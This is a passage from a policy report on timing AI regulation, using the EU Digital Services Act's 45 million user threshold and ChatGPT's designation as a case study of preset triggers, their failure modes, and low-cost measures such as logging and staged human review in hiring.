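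The formula counts some cases in which acting now would not help. A rule started in December 2026 takes effect in December 2028, and in the example there is about a 5 percent chance that human review will have locked in by then. Excluding those cases lowers the useful probability from 21 to 16 percent, so the regulator should wait after all, or choose a measure it can introduce faster. But if K were €130 million instead of €100 million, the limit would be about 15 percent and the regulator should act. The formula cannot settle a case this close, because nobody knows E and K that precisely.

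Waiting is worthwhile only if it produces knowledge. If nobody collects data in the meantime, E will be as large at the next review as it is now. The risk of lock-in also accumulates with each delay. A regulator that waits through four reviews, with a 15 percent chance of lock-in each time, has a 48 percent chance of being too late.

The formula also compares averages, which is reasonable for an agency that makes many decisions of similar size but not for a single disaster that a sector could not recover from. If the early rule could itself lock in, as the nuclear rules did, E may exceed K. The ratio is then above 1, and acting is never justified under the formula.

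### The 45 million user threshold

A regulator can make part of the decision in advance by setting a trigger, an indicator value that prompts a stated step. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers tied to observable developments, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without help. They warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if capabilities change quickly in the late 2020s.

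The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, already uses a preset trigger. Services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of the population, face its strictest duties. They must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. According to the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), the Commission must adjust the 45 million threshold if the EU's population changes by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level.

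Every platform and search engine must publish its average number of monthly users every six months. The Commission then designates the services above the threshold, and each has four months to comply. Designation can be quick. The first figures were due on 17 February 2023, and the Commission designated 19 services on 25 April. The online shop Shein opened its marketplace to other sellers in the EU in June 2023, reported 108 million users in February 2024 and was designated two months later.

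ChatGPT took much longer. Only its search function counts towards the total. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from the news site GDN Online, the fourth from PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

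| Six months to | Monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | Below the threshold |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | Below the threshold |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | Commission begins assessing the figure |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | Commission designates ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | Strictest duties apply by January 2027 |

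If growth was steady between the second and third readings, the six-month average passed 45 million in mid-April 2025. OpenAI did not have to report this until its next six-month period ended on 30 September. Designation came 11 months after that, and the duties begin four months later. About 20 months will have passed between crossing the threshold and the start of the duties, during which use rose to four times the threshold.

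The longest delay came while the Commission decided whether a chatbot was legally a search engine. A spokesman said that it would judge language models "case-by-case", according to GDN Online. In *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*, Brandstätter (2026) found the assessment still unfinished in late April 2026. The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web.

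Even so, the trigger covered a product that did not exist when the EU adopted the law in October 2022, and legislators did not have to amend the law. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, regard this as evidence that the law does not depend on a particular technology. The EU's law named a function and a number of users, while China's rules, issued a month later, named a kind of technology and soon needed replacing.

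### How triggers fail

#### Measuring the wrong thing

The 159 million people who used ChatGPT's search function were only some of its European users. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the ordinary chat function does not necessarily search the web, and that it is unclear how far the strictest duties extend to it. A user count also measures reach rather than dependence. A trigger based on the share of banks using AI agents would have gone off long ago, while one based on the share letting agents make payments unsupervised would not have.

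#### Disputes over the count

The fashion site Zalando sells its own goods and hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it a platform under the law. Zalando estimated from the value of sales that about 30 million people used it as a platform, but the Commission counted all 83 million visitors. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (General Court of the European Union, 2025) explains that the Commission could do this because Zalando could not show which visitors had not seen other sellers' products. Zalando said it would appeal, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

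The ruling suggests a principle for AI triggers. If an employer cannot show which applications a person read, the regulator could count every application as screened by AI. Employers would then have a reason to keep records.

#### Gaming

Companies supply the figures that decide whether the strictest duties apply to them. PPC Land reports that the game platform Roblox was designated with 46.6 million users, 1.6 million above the threshold, and that the Commission ended the adult site Stripchat's designation in May 2025, after which the extra duties lapsed. There is no sign that either company manipulated its count, but a service near the threshold has a reason to choose the method that gives the lower number. Triggers based on AI use in hiring would be easier to manipulate, because an employer could have a recruiter click "approve" on every ranking and report that people make the decisions.

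#### No duty to act

The law sets no deadline for designation, and designation does not guarantee enforcement. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. A trigger for AI could include a deadline and a default. For example, a registration duty could begin six months after adoption passes a set level unless the regulator publishes reasons to stop it.

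#### Setting the level too high

A regulator can set a trigger level by counting back from lock-in, as it does to find the latest start date. Suppose audits become hard to add once AI scores 50 percent of a sector's job applications, and adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 80 percent and a growth rate of 0.6 per year. If a rule takes two years to work and adoption figures are a year old when they arrive, the trigger must be the adoption rate three years before lock-in, which is 17 percent.

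With a growth rate of 1.0, that level would be only 6 percent. Because the figures arrive late, a trigger left at 17 percent would go off less than ten months before lock-in, and the rule would start working more than a year too late. The regulator should therefore set the level to allow for faster growth than it expects, or add a second trigger that responds to the speed of the rise. Either change will cause more false alarms, so the first step after a trigger goes off should be inexpensive.

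### Steps to take before any trigger

Some measures cost little even if the feared harm never appears. The staff time below is for the firm in the earlier example, which receives 200,000 applications a year.

| Step | What it costs | What it preserves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A form for each firm; a database and staff to check entries | A list of users and the dates they began | Firms decide that the rule does not cover them |
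| Logs | Storage, contract terms and the protection of personal data | Evidence of past decisions | Vendors keep scores but not the model versions behind them |
| Manual fallback | About 330 hours a year to read 1 percent of applications | Staff who can judge unaided | Recruiters see the AI's score before they decide |
| Expiry date | A new review or vote each time; uncertainty for firms | The power to drop a bad rule | A useful rule lapses because nobody renews it |

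The first three steps lower K, the cost of acting late, because a regulator who starts late will at least have records and trained people. An expiry date lowers E, the cost of a badly aimed rule. If half of a €20 million cost would come after the rule's third year, a three-year expiry date cuts E to €10 million and lowers the probability needed to justify acting from 20 to 10 percent. Expiry dates work well for requirements that firms can easily stop following, such as audits, but poorly for logging, because a one-year gap in the records is permanent.

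Gans treats investment in reducing harm as insurance and finds that it partly replaces learning. If the damage in his reversible example were 2 instead of 4, finding out early whether AI was harmful would be worth a third as much. A regulator with good safeguards therefore has less reason to rush adoption to gain information. Gans also recommends public funding for several competing kinds of AI system, because a regulator who discovers a harm needs an alternative to move firms to. This costs far more than a register, but it addresses the problem that kept the nuclear industry on one type of reactor.

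Each of these steps has drawbacks. Logs of job applications contain sensitive data that someone could steal, and small firms pay more per decision to keep them. Exempting the smallest firms would reduce the burden with little loss of coverage if large employers handle most applications.

### After lock-in

A regulator that has missed the lock-in point can still choose how to spread the cost of a retrofit.

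Applying the rule to new systems first is the easiest option politically, because nobody has to change what they already use. But it leaves the people judged by old systems without the rule's protection, and newer vendors must compete with exempt products. If firms replace 20 percent of their remaining old systems each year, 51 percent of the original ones are still exempt after three years and 33 percent after five. If the exemption persuades firms to replace only 10 percent a year, the shares are 73 and 59 percent. Exemptions can last a long time, as they did under the American medical device law of 1976, so they need an end date.

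A regulator with legal power over vendors can reach many users through one change by starting with the vendors, as the FCA did with LIBOR. Vendors will pass some of the cost on to customers. Large vendors can absorb the cost more easily than small ones, so the rule may increase the market concentration that made it practical. The rule also misses anything customers set up themselves.

A dated phase-out is the most expensive option, but it can deal with old systems that the other two leave in place. It needs a working substitute and a date that firms believe. The LIBOR phase-out had both and still took more than seven years.

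For human review, the substitute is trained staff, and twenty newly hired recruiters who have forgotten how to work unaided will not make good decisions the next day. A regulator could require the firm with 200,000 applications to have people read 1 percent of them in the first year, 5 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. The work would rise from about 330 hours in the first year to 3,300 in the third, or from a fifth of a recruiter's time to two full-time recruiters. The firm would still rely on AI for the other 90 percent in the third year, but the regulator could compare a growing sample of unaided decisions with the tool's and use the differences to decide whether to go further.
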